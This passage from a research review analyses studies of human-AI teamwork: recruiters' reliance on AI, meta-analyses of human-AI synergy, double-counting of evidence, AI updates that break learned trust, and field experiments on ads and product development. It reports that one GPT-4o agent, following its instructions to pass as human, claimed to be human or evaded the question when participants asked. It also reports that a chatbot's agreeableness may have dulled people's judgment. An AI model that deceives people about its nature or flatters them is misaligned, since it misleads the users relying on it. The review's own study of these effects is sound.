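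The simulation's decline is unsurprising, since the researchers assumed that AI encourages specialisation and that too much specialisation harms teamwork. The second assumption appeared earlier in *An Initial Dynamic Model of Transactive Memory Systems* (Anderson and Lewis, 2005), which modelled teams in which people learn by doing, staff turnover causes the group to forget, and excessive specialisation can reduce later productivity. A later model of the same kind, in *A Dynamic Model of Individual and Collective Learning Amid Disruption*, suggests that disrupting individual learning can sometimes help an organisation in the long run, whereas disrupting collective learning hurts it both immediately and later.

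The simulation is most useful for showing that a large early gain can be followed by a decline. The exact timing and size depend on the numbers the researchers put in. Even at the end, the simulated team was three times as productive as at the start. To know whether AI made the team worse off, one would have to compare it with a simulated team that spent the same years learning without AI.

Some evidence from real teams supports part of the mechanism. In *Intelligent Machines and Teamwork*, Yan, Lewis and colleagues had teams use an AI assistant for a collaborative task. Under some conditions, the assistant helped the teams' performance at first but harmed the later development of a transactive memory system. This supports the idea that AI can interfere with shared knowledge, but not the simulation's particular figures or its five-year timeline.

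*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* applies a similar idea to all of society. In its model, people who work something out for themselves also add a little to what everyone knows, and AI advice gives them less reason to make the effort. Both models treat shared knowledge partly as a by-product of work that AI can take over.

Team Agent could help or harm coordination. When it found the forgotten design document, the leads learned about a colleague's work that they would otherwise have missed. But if people always ask the agent who is working on what, they may stop having the conversations where they used to find out. An agent that only helps each person with their own job seems more likely to cause the problem seen in the simulation than one that connects people with each other's work.

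Anderson also argues, based on separate research into coding with AI, that organisations with less experienced workers should rely less on AI tools. Novices get more help at first but are less able to spot shortcuts that will make later work harder. Kogut similarly advises partnering AI only with highly skilled workers, though Anderson worries that novices will miss the AI's mistakes, not that it will disrupt their routines.

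Anderson suggests that teams might protect collective knowledge by spending more time in meetings or occasionally swapping duties. Both would use up some of the time AI saves. A quicker first step would be to ask team members every few months who knows what and compare their answers, which could reveal a loss of shared knowledge while output is still rising.

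## Accurate advice that leads to worse decisions

Anderson worries that novices will miss an AI's mistakes. Experienced people may miss them too, if the AI is right so often that checking its work seems pointless. Dell'Acqua tested this with professional recruiters in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. Recruiters given a more accurate AI spent less time on each application than those given a less accurate one, and made worse decisions by one of two measures.

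In most of the experiments below, an AI recommends an answer and a person makes the final decision. The two mainly have to coordinate on whose answer to use.

### Recruiters with a good AI and a bad one

Dell'Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters to review 44 applications each for a software engineering job. The recruiters had to choose whom to interview based only on mathematical ability, and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. The applications described real people who had taken a maths test in an international survey of adult skills, so Dell'Acqua knew which decisions were right.

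A quarter of the recruiters worked without AI. The others received recommendations from a "bad" AI that was right about 75% of the time, a "good" one that was right about 85% of the time, or a "perfect" one that reported the correct answer. Dell'Acqua told recruiters how accurate their AI was. They got feedback on 12 practice applications and then judged the other 32 without feedback.

Dell'Acqua measured accuracy in two ways. One was the share of correct decisions. The other was a ten-point scale that also took confidence into account, so that a confident mistake scored lowest. After adjusting for recruiters' characteristics, the averages were:

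| | No AI | Bad AI | Good AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Score on the ten-point scale | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Recommendations followed | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |

The evidence that the good AI led to worse decisions than the bad one is weak. The gap in correct decisions could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52), and the gap on the ten-point scale is borderline significant (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the adjustments).

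The difference in time is much clearer (p < 0.01). But recruiters with the good AI spent about as long on each application as those with no AI, so the difference seems to come more from the bad AI making people work harder than from the good AI making them work less. The number of times recruiters clicked to see more of an application did not differ detectably.

### When checking stops being worthwhile

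Dell'Acqua explains the idea with a model in which a recruiter can either accept the AI's advice or make an effort to find the right answer. Suppose a correct decision is worth 1 to the recruiter, and careful checking always finds the right answer but costs 0.2:

1. With an AI that is right 75% of the time, accepting its advice is worth 0.75 and checking is worth 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The recruiter checks, and every decision is correct.
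2. With an AI that is right 85% of the time, accepting its advice is worth 0.85. The recruiter stops checking, and 15% of decisions are wrong.

The better AI makes the recruiter better off but leads to worse decisions for the employer. In Dell'Acqua's full model, the AI's confidence also varies between candidates, and the recruiter checks only the candidates about whom the AI is less confident.

This depends heavily on how much people can improve on the AI's advice by checking it. In the experiment, recruiters without AI were right only 72.3% of the time, so even careful work was a poor substitute for an AI that was right 85% of the time. Collins (2024) points out in *Human-AI collaboration* that recruiters with the good AI would have done much better by accepting all its advice.

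At that follow rate, these recruiters overrode the good AI on about 26 of every 100 applications. To get 74.4% correct, they must have corrected about 8 of its mistakes and replaced about 18 right answers with wrong ones. They also accepted about 7 of its 15 mistakes. This suggests that they sometimes trusted the AI too much, but much more often trusted it too little.

Recruiters followed the bad AI on only 53% of applications, which is harder to explain. Someone who ignored it completely would still agree with it on about 61% if their mistakes were unrelated to its mistakes. Recruiters may have deliberately gone against it, or the measure may be unreliable. Either way, the good AI's users made about 11 more harmful changes than helpful ones per 100 applications, because that figure depends only on the accuracy rates.

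Collins also doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate. The recruiters read that the good AI had performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", while the bad one had performed "well" and made "some mistakes". This wording may have affected how hard they worked, separately from the AI's real accuracy.

Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the bad AI's benefit. The perfect AI produced a gain of 11 percentage points for them and 17 for inexperienced recruiters, apparently because the experienced ones were more willing to overrule it. These comparisons are rough because only about 50 recruiters across all four conditions had little experience.

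Dell'Acqua does not recommend giving people worse AI. The HBS AI Institute's summary of the research, *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, suggests other ways to keep people attentive, such as asking them to engage with a case before they see the AI's recommendation. But involvement alone may not be enough. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used language-model agents for everyday tasks such as booking flights and paying credit card bills. Taking part in the planning and execution helped people fix some errors, but it did not calibrate their trust. The researchers suggest that plausible-looking plans misled people into trusting agents that were wrong.

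### Beating the person and beating the better of the two

The recruiters with the good AI did slightly better than those without AI but much worse than the AI alone. This pattern is common. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, all of which reported how well people did alone, AI did alone and the two did together.

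The researchers compared results across different tasks using Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations. Combinations of people and AI beat people alone by 0.64, but fell short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23.

In one experiment, people tried to detect fake hotel reviews. People alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 69%. Working with the AI made people 14 percentage points more accurate, but the pair was still 4 points less accurate than the AI alone. The complementarity ratio is 69/73, or about 0.95. As with the food-editing task, this result counts as a failure only if the AI could do the job alone, which legal or ethical reasons may rule out.

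### What changes when the person is stronger

Combinations of people and AI did better than either alone when the people were stronger (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (g = −0.54). The researchers who ran the hotel review experiment also had people identify birds, with the same interface and an equally accurate AI. This time people were better than the AI, and the combination did better than either alone.

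A rough calculation shows how well people chose between their own answer and the AI's. It assumes that their mistakes were unrelated, and that the final answer was right whenever both were right and wrong whenever both were wrong. Out of 100 cases:

| | Hotel reviews | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| People alone right | 55 | 81 |
| AI alone right | 73 | 73 |
| Right together | 69 | 90 |
| Cases in which exactly one was right | 48 | 36 |
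| Of these, cases in which people chose the right answer | 29 (60%) | 31 (86%) |
| Of these, cases won by always siding with the stronger party | 33 (69%) | 22 (61%) |

People were good at recognising when the AI's answer was better than their own in the bird task, but in the hotel review task they would have done better to accept the AI's answer every time. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging whose answer to trust.

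Another, simpler reason may be that the person had the final say in more than 95% of the systems. A person who does the task better than the AI can match the better of their two scores by ignoring the AI, and any good advice they accept improves on that. A person who does it worse has to give up their own judgment to match the AI, which many people find hard.

The effect of combining people and AI also depended on the type of task. On average, it was negative for decision tasks, in which people chose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27), and positive for creation tasks, such as writing or making images (g = 0.19). Only 34 of the 370 results came from creation tasks, and their average was not significantly different from zero, but the difference between the two types of task was significant (p = 0.006).

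Vaccaro and colleagues think that creation tasks make it easier for the person and the AI to each do what they do best. For example, a person can supply the idea for a picture and the AI can fill in the details. In most decision tasks, the person and the AI both made the whole decision, so one of them was often redundant. Only three experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. The average effect in those experiments was positive (g = 0.22), but three are too few to draw a conclusion.

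Overall, it made no significant difference whether the AI explained its advice or showed how confident it was. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the same research and offers a possible reason, which is that most experiments never told participants whether their decisions had been right. Explanations were associated with better results than the person or the AI achieved alone when participants got this feedback, and with worse results when they didn't. People may need to see how decisions turn out before they can tell a good explanation from one that only sounds good.

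### Does the pattern hold for newer AI?

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that most systems in the 2024 analysis were classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories, and that the experiments came before today's leading language models.

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI. They used AI agents to find the research and extract the results, so they could update the analysis as new experiments appear. By October 2026 it covered 1,955 results from 420 papers.

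| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The pattern has barely changed, even though the two analyses share almost no experiments. The larger loss in 2026 doesn't show that people have become worse at working with AI. The margins of error overlap, and the average shrinks to −0.20 without eight outlying experiments. A better AI also raises the standard people and AI together have to meet.

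Only 171 of the 1,955 results included the AI's performance on its own, so the second comparison covers a small and possibly unusual part of the research. The analysis also included only peer-reviewed studies, which take time to publish, so many of the models are probably well behind current ones. Combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task (p = 0.031), in line with the earlier suggestion, but the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

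Conversation may help people use an AI more selectively. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) analysed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions alone and then with a language model. People alone answered 55.5% of questions correctly, and GPT-4o, a model from 2024, answered 71% correctly. People working with GPT-4o did better than either did alone. People even improved on questions that the AI could not answer by itself.

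The researchers found a very different result in a second set of data, in which 1,621 people either worked alone or received written advice and explanations from an AI they couldn't talk to. On every question the AI got wrong, people with its advice did worse than people without it. This is direct evidence that bad advice from a generally useful AI can mislead people. The two sets of data used different tasks and AI systems, so the difference in results can't be attributed to conversation alone.

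### Counting the same evidence twice

Correct evidence from an AI can still lead someone to the wrong decision if they don't realise they already have that evidence. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) analyses this problem, which economists call correlation neglect.

Suppose a doctor has to decide whether a patient's wrist is broken, and thinks at first that the chances are even:

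1. The X-ray has a faint line that is three times as common in broken wrists as in unbroken ones. This makes the odds of a break 3 to 1.
2. The patient can move the wrist without pain, which is six times as common when it isn't broken. The odds fall to 3 to 6, or a 33% chance of a break. The doctor correctly leans towards no break.
3. An AI that has seen only the X-ray reports a 75% chance of a break, because of the same faint line.
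4. The doctor treats this as new evidence and multiplies the odds by three again. They become 9 to 6, or a 60% chance, and the doctor now decides that the wrist is broken.

The AI's estimate was reasonable given what it had seen. The error came from combining the two opinions as if they were independent. In MIT's announcement, published on WebWire as *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, researcher Amine Bennouna compares such an AI to an echo chamber.

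Trusting the AI less would protect the doctor here. If she gave its evidence half weight, she would multiply the odds by the square root of three, about 1.7. Her estimate of the chance of a break would be 46%, and she would keep her original decision. But if the AI had noticed something she hadn't, giving its evidence half weight would waste useful information.

In the model, a worker adds up the two sets of evidence as

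own evidence + b × AI's evidence

where b is the worker's trust in the AI, and b = 1 means giving its evidence full weight. Both sets are on a logarithmic scale, so that adding them does the same as multiplying the odds. The overlap is the share of the AI's evidence that the worker already has. For a worker who ignores overlap, a weak AI can lower accuracy if

overlap > 1 − b/2

At full trust, this means an overlap above 50%. At half trust, it means an overlap above 75%.

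A more capable AI can then lower the worker's accuracy further, because it gives the worker more evidence to count twice. Suppose a worker is right 76.0% of the time alone, fully trusts the AI and already has 90% of the AI's evidence. By the paper's formula, an AI that is right 59% of the time lowers the worker's accuracy to 75.4%, and one that is right 65% of the time lowers it to 75.1%. An AI that is right more than about 74% of the time raises the worker's accuracy above 76.0%, because it supplies enough new evidence to outweigh the double counting.

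The losses in this example are small, and the formula implies that a worker at full trust can never lose more than about 1.4 percentage points on average. A worker who trusts the AI more than they should can lose more. In the paper's main model, any AI weak enough to harm the worker is also less accurate than the team. The team therefore can't do worse than both of its members would alone, although WebWire says a team with these problems will.

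Kong and colleagues also tested the model on part of the data that Riedl and Weidmann used, where double counting does not seem to have been the main problem. Only about 7% of GPT-4o's evidence and 13% of the smaller Llama-3.1-8b's overlapped with what people already had. People gave the AI only about a quarter of the weight they should have. With trust that low, the overlap would have to exceed about 86% before a weak AI could do harm.

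People using GPT-4o were right 85.1% of the time, while the model alone was right 88.4%. When the two disagreed, people followed the model in 70% of cases. In a simulation, always taking the answer more likely to be right meant following the model in 92% of those cases and raised accuracy to 87.7%. With Llama, however, the same kind of rule was 1.4 points less accurate than people were, possibly because people could read the model's reasoning and spot its flaws.

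The same experiment supports opposite conclusions about whether people working with GPT-4o beat GPT-4o alone. Kong and colleagues used only cases in which people had first answered alone and the AI had then recommended a definite answer. They put GPT-4o's own accuracy at 88.4%, whereas Riedl and Weidmann put it at 71%, a difference more than large enough to reverse the result.

### An update that breaks learned trust

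People who use an AI for long enough may learn when to rely on it, but an update can make that knowledge wrong. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose AI predicts which patients will return to hospital. The AI is right 95% of the time, and she has learned that she can trust it with elderly patients. A new version is right 98% of the time but makes mistakes with elderly patients.

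Suppose she sees 1,000 patients, of whom 200 are elderly. She accepts the AI's advice about the elderly and checks the rest herself, catching every mistake:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| AI's mistakes with elderly patients | 0 | 20 |
| AI's mistakes with other patients | 50 | 0 |
| Mistakes that reach a patient | 0 | 20 |

The team makes 20 more mistakes even though the AI makes 30 fewer. The doctor now accepts advice she should check and wastes time checking 800 predictions that are all correct. Her overall level of trust could be exactly right for an AI that is 98% accurate, and she could still trust its advice about the wrong patients.

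Bansal and colleagues measure this problem with a compatibility score:

C = cases both versions get right / cases the old version gets right

A score of C = 1 means the new version makes no new mistakes. In the example, the old version was right about 950 patients and the new one is still right about 930 of them, so C is 930/950, or about 0.98. All 20 new mistakes are among elderly patients, where the doctor doesn't check the AI, and the score for that group is 180/200, or 0.90. A developer therefore needs to know where people rely on the AI as well as how many new mistakes it makes.

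The researchers tested AI updates in an online game. In each of 150 rounds, an AI called Marvin judged whether an object was defective. Players earned 4 cents for accepting a correct judgment and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could instead have the answer worked out for them, which was always right but earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, so accepting every judgment earned nothing on average (0.80 × 4 − 0.20 × 16 = 0). To make money, players had to learn which objects Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares.

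After 75 rounds, an update raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. For some players, the updated Marvin made mistakes only on objects it had also got wrong before, for example small blue squares instead of all blue squares. These players scored higher than they would have without the update. For others, Marvin also began to make mistakes on objects it used to get right, and these players scored lower than they would have without the update.

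The payoffs help explain why. A player who knew exactly when to trust Marvin earned an average of 0.80 × 4 = 3.2 cents a round before the update and could earn 0.85 × 4 = 3.4 cents afterwards. Over the remaining 75 rounds, the better AI was worth at most 15 cents to such a player, less than the 16 cents that accepting one unexpected mistake cost.

The researchers set a high penalty for mistakes to imitate high-stakes work, so an incompatible update would probably do less harm where mistakes matter less. Scores also stabilized again once players had learned the new pattern. Players found out immediately whether Marvin was right, but a doctor might wait weeks to learn whether a patient came back.

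Ordinary training does little to prevent such updates. Bansal and colleagues trained programs on 200 examples and then retrained them on 5,000, using real data on reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital. The new versions ranked cases better in every test, but their compatibility scores were only 0.40 to 0.76. A score of 0.40 means that the new version makes mistakes on 60% of the cases that the old one got right.

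The researchers' remedy is to add a penalty during retraining for mistakes on cases the old version got right:

total penalty = ordinary penalty for mistakes + w × penalty for new mistakes

A higher w makes the new version more compatible. In Bansal and colleagues' tests, developers could gain some compatibility with almost no loss in performance, but increasing it further made the new version noticeably less accurate. If some new mistakes are unavoidable, the researchers suggest explaining to users how the AI has changed, so that they don't have to find out from their own errors.

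## Field experiments in which AI partners raised output

Working with AI improved people's output in two large experiments, one on making advertisements and one on developing products. These experiments are the strongest evidence against a general claim that capable AI harms teams, but neither clearly shows that an existing human team does better when an AI joins it.

### Advertisements made with a person or an AI

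Ju and Aral (2026), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, randomly assigned 2,234 people to work online with either another person or an AI agent. Each pair had 40 minutes to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report. Partners could chat, edit the same text, and choose or generate images. The researchers offered $100 prizes based on both the number and quality of the ads.

The agent ran on GPT-4o. Every ten seconds, the software prompted it to act or wait, so it could act without being asked. It could do everything a human partner could except submit an ad.

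| | With a person | With an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ads per person | 3.85 | 5.78 |
| Ads per pair | 7.62 | 5.78 |

People working with the AI made 50% more ads each than people in human pairs, but the pairs made more in total because they had twice as many people. Giving each member of a pair an agent would therefore raise output, while replacing one member with an agent would lower it by 24%.

It is also unclear how much the agent contributed, because no participant worked alone. If a person could make 5.78 ads alone, the agent added nothing, and the experiment only shows that human partners slow each other down. If a person could make four, the agent added almost two. Ju and Aral consider the agent a partial substitute for a second person, because in earlier research AI made individuals more productive.

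The rules may have slowed the human pairs too. Both members had to confirm each ad before submitting it, whereas someone working with the AI could submit alone. On the other hand, the researchers excluded 83 human pairs because one partner dropped out or ran out of time, so the comparison misses the practical advantage of an agent that never leaves.

### Better text, worse images and less variety

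Another 1,168 people rated the ads on seven-point scales. Ads made with the AI scored 0.32 points higher for text and 0.14 points lower for images than the other ads. Raters were about equally likely to say they would click on ads from either group.

Ju and Aral suggest that GPT-4o wrote well but was poor at judging which images would catch people's attention. Alternatively, two people may choose better images than one, in which case the image scores fell because a human partner was missing, regardless of what the AI did.

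People working with the AI may have scored higher on text partly because they left fewer ads unfinished. Raters judged whether the text was "present, clear, relevant, and engaging", and people working with the AI filled in each part of the text 15 to 17 percentage points more often. An ad without a headline would probably score low even if the rest was good.

The ads made with the AI were also more alike. The researchers turned each ad's text into a vector, as in the analysis of the student chats, and measured its distance from the average ad in the same condition. This distance was roughly a third smaller for ads made with the AI. People who left more of the writing to the agent also produced more typical ads.

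### More messages and fewer edits

People working with the AI sent 56% more messages and made 73% fewer direct edits to the text than people working with a human partner. The AI did 58% of the text work. With the AI, about 55% of messages were about the task throughout the session. In human pairs, this share fell from 41% in the first third to 31% in the last, and people wrote more to build rapport or express feelings.

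The agent's instructions may account for part of this change. It had to ask for confirmation before every action, make suggestions and prompt a silent partner with questions. People who answered those questions sent more messages about the task. An agent that worked without asking questions or making suggestions might have led to much less conversation.

In human pairs, people whose share of social and emotional messages was ten percentage points higher made about 0.4 more ads. This relationship disappeared when people worked with the AI. Ju and Aral argue that focusing on the task made people more productive with the AI, but their estimates imply a gain of only about 0.05 ads for every ten percentage points of added task focus. The researchers did not vary how people communicated, so pairs may have chatted more because they were doing well.

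The instructions also told the agent to pretend to be human. In 97 sessions, participants asked about its identity or mentioned an AI system by name. In its first response, the agent admitted to being an AI in 37 of these sessions, claimed to be human in 28 and evaded the question in 32. Of the people who worked with it, 94.5% thought it was an AI. But only 57.4% of people with a human partner were confident that the partner was human. The others may have treated their partner partly as a machine, which would make the human pairs a less natural comparison.

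### The field test on X

Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social media platform X for 20 days. Users saw them 4.9 million times and clicked 7,546 times. The two kinds of ad did not differ significantly in click rate, cost per click or how long people spent viewing the report.

Each extra point in an ad's text rating was associated with a click rate about 3.5% higher. Ads made with the AI scored about a third of a point higher for text, so Ju and Aral estimate that better text raised these ads' click rate by about 1%. At the average click rate, this is about 15 extra clicks for every million times an ad appears.

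They argue that the overall result hides this gain. But the estimate depends on a correlation between ratings and clicks, and the gain is much smaller than the test's margin of error. Ads made with the AI could plausibly have had a click rate from 6% lower to 4% higher than the others. The test also compared individual ads, so it did not measure the benefit of having more ads to choose from.

### Product development at Procter & Gamble

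In the second experiment, *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2026) studied 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. In one-day online workshops in 2024, participants worked on real problems from their own business units, such as new products or packaging. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without a chatbot based on GPT-4. Every pair had one commercial specialist and one research and development specialist.

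Experts scored the solutions without knowing who had used AI. In the table, quality and emotions are in standard deviations relative to people who worked alone without AI. The emotion columns compare how people's feelings changed during the task.

| | Quality | Solutions in the top 10% | Average words | Positive emotions | Negative emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 0 | 5.8% | 381 | 0 | 0 |
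| Two people | +0.24 | 9.5% | 412 | +0.27 | +0.14 |
| One person with AI | +0.37 | 7.7% | 886 | +0.46 | −0.23 |
| Two people with AI | +0.39 | 15.0% | 925 | +0.64 | −0.24 |

One person with AI did at least as well as two people without it. The evidence that AI helped pairs is much weaker. Pairs with AI scored 0.15 standard deviations higher than pairs without it, but a difference this large could easily arise by chance (p = 0.24).

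The researchers see the 15% figure as a sign that AI and teamwork are especially powerful together. But a pair uses twice as many people as someone working alone. If two people each worked alone with AI, and their chances were independent, the probability that at least one would produce a top solution is

1 − (1 − 0.077)² ≈ 14.8%

This is almost the same as the pair's 15%. The company would have to identify the better of the two solutions, but it would also have a second one to use.

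AI also seems to have saved time. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, a One Useful Thing article about an earlier version of the paper, co-author Ethan Mollick puts the saving at 12% to 16%. This result does not appear in the main text of the journal article.

### Mixing expertise

Without AI, commercial specialists working alone tended to propose commercial solutions, and research specialists proposed technical ones. With AI, this difference disappeared. Pairs without AI also tended to favor one type of solution, possibly because one specialist dominated the discussion, while pairs with AI produced more balanced solutions.

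This could mean that the chatbot helped colleagues combine their knowledge. It could also have drawn everyone towards the same middle ground, since solutions written with AI were more similar. Testing afterwards what each person understood about their partner's specialty would help distinguish these explanations.

People who rarely worked on product development benefited too. Without AI, pairs of two such people did no better than a person alone. One such person with AI scored 0.32 standard deviations higher, about the same as a pair that included someone with more experience. In the Mario kitchen, by contrast, the AI harmed the less skilled teams most.

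The improvement in mood is harder to interpret. Participants had signed up for the workshop partly to learn about AI, so those who got to use it may have enjoyed the novelty. The drop in negative emotions among pairs was also no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for participants' backgrounds.

### What "teammate" meant

People used the chatbot as a tool, although the researchers call it a "cybernetic teammate". After an hour's training, they typed requests and decided what to do with the answers. When they worked in pairs, one member shared their screen on a video call. The chatbot could not interrupt them or change their document by itself.

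Researchers often call an AI assistant a "teammate" even if it acts only when the user prompts it. Qadri and colleagues cite Hughes and Habli, who reviewed 53 experiments and found that nearly half of the research on AI "teammates" concerned such assistants. Mollick also acknowledges that chatbots "are not really built for teamwork".

The Procter & Gamble experiment shows that AI can provide some of what a colleague provides, such as ideas from another field. It provides little evidence about an agent that decides for itself when to act. Ju and Aral's agent could do that, although its instructions were to ask first.

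### Work that can be divided, checked and redone

One hypothesis is that an agent's competence carries over to a team when its mistakes are cheap to catch. Making ads and developing products differ from cooking in a shared kitchen in several ways that could matter:

| | Ads and product ideas | A shared kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Division | One partner can write while the other looks for an image | Both need the same floor and pots |
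| Checking | People can read a draft before using it | A move takes effect at once |
| Redoing | People can rewrite a bad sentence | The team can't get back the time lost in a collision |
| Timing | A late reply does little harm | A late move can block a partner |
| Final decision | A person decides what to submit | Every player's moves count |

A simple calculation shows why this could matter. Let p be the chance that something the agent does is useful, and g the time it saves if it is. If a person checks everything first, which takes time c, and catches every mistake, the average time saved is

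p × g − c

If the agent's actions take effect at once and each mistake costs the team time d, it is

p × g − (1 − p) × d

Suppose a useful action by an agent saves ten minutes, checking an action takes two, and an unchecked mistake wastes 20. An agent that is right 60% of the time saves an average of four minutes per action if someone checks every action, but loses two if nobody does. It breaks even at 20% accuracy with checking and 67% without.

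People in Ju and Aral's experiment seemed to check the agent's work, and they kept about three quarters of its text. In the three minutes after someone first praised the agent's work, its share of the writing rose by 6.6 percentage points. Praise had no such effect in human pairs. At Procter & Gamble, many people kept more than 75% of the chatbot's sentences in their solutions, but others kept none and used the chatbot only for ideas or feedback.

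Other results fit the hypothesis less well. People who left more of the writing to Ju and Aral's agent produced better text but fewer ads. At Procter & Gamble, participants came up with five ideas and chose one to develop. Pairs without AI chose their best idea about 50% of the time, compared with about 37% for people with AI. The researchers suggest that the chatbot's tendency to agree may have made people less critical. AI improved the ideas enough that the chosen ones were still better on average, but a weaker AI might not have made up for the worse choices. In the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, people also usually had the final say, but people and AI together still did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

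Neither experiment varied how the work was organised, so they can't test the hypothesis directly. Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026), in *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration*, came closer with 194 pairs of employees at the clothing retailer Gap. Each pair had 30 minutes to write a one-page plan and could use Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Half the pairs worked however they liked, while the others had to meet by video, discuss the plan and have Copilot write a draft from the transcript.

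Pairs that worked freely scored 15.6 out of 22, while pairs that followed a fixed procedure scored 10.7. Four of the 97 free pairs failed to produce a document, compared with 26 of the 97 fixed-procedure pairs. These results fit the idea that AI helps more when people don't have to synchronize their work.

However, the free pairs worked in the morning and the others in the afternoon. The AI that graded the plans favoured longer ones, which accounts for about a third of the gap. Some pairs could not connect for the meeting. The procedure also set how pairs used Copilot, so the requirement to work at the same time may not have been the main problem.

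In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) randomly gave Copilot to about half of 7,137 office workers at 66 companies. Regular users spent 31% less time on email, a habit they could change on their own, but no less time in meetings, which depend on other people. However, most of their close colleagues did not have Copilot, and the researchers did not measure work quality.

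A more direct test would use the same agent and task with two editing setups. In one, the agent would edit the ad immediately. In the other, it would put each change in a separate draft for the person to accept or reject. If the hypothesis is right, making the agent worse should do much more harm in the first setup.

### What the experiments did not measure

Neither experiment measured trust between colleagues. In Ju and Aral's experiment, people working with the agent had no human teammate. The pairs at Procter & Gamble had human teammates, but the researchers asked about emotions such as enthusiasm and frustration. Someone can enjoy a day with a chatbot and still learn less about what a colleague knows or whether that colleague is reliable. Most of the partners barely knew each other, so the experiment also can't show how AI affects a relationship built over years.

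The researchers also did not test how well people later worked without AI. Participants may have learned from the chatbot's suggestions and improved, or they may have had less practice at working things out with a colleague. Having everyone solve a new problem without AI a month later, with the same partner if they had one, would help show which effect is larger.

Solutions written with AI were more than twice as long, so any time the writers saved may have been partly offset by extra reading for people outside the pair. Unlike a busy manager, the experts who scored the solutions had no time limit.

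Similar ideas could also be a problem for a company that needs only a few great ones. Suppose 20 pairs each have an independent 10% chance of producing a successful idea. The company's chance of at least one success is 88%. If AI raises each idea's chance to 12% but the pairs come up with only ten different ideas, the company's chance of at least one success falls to 72%, even though each pair is more likely to succeed.
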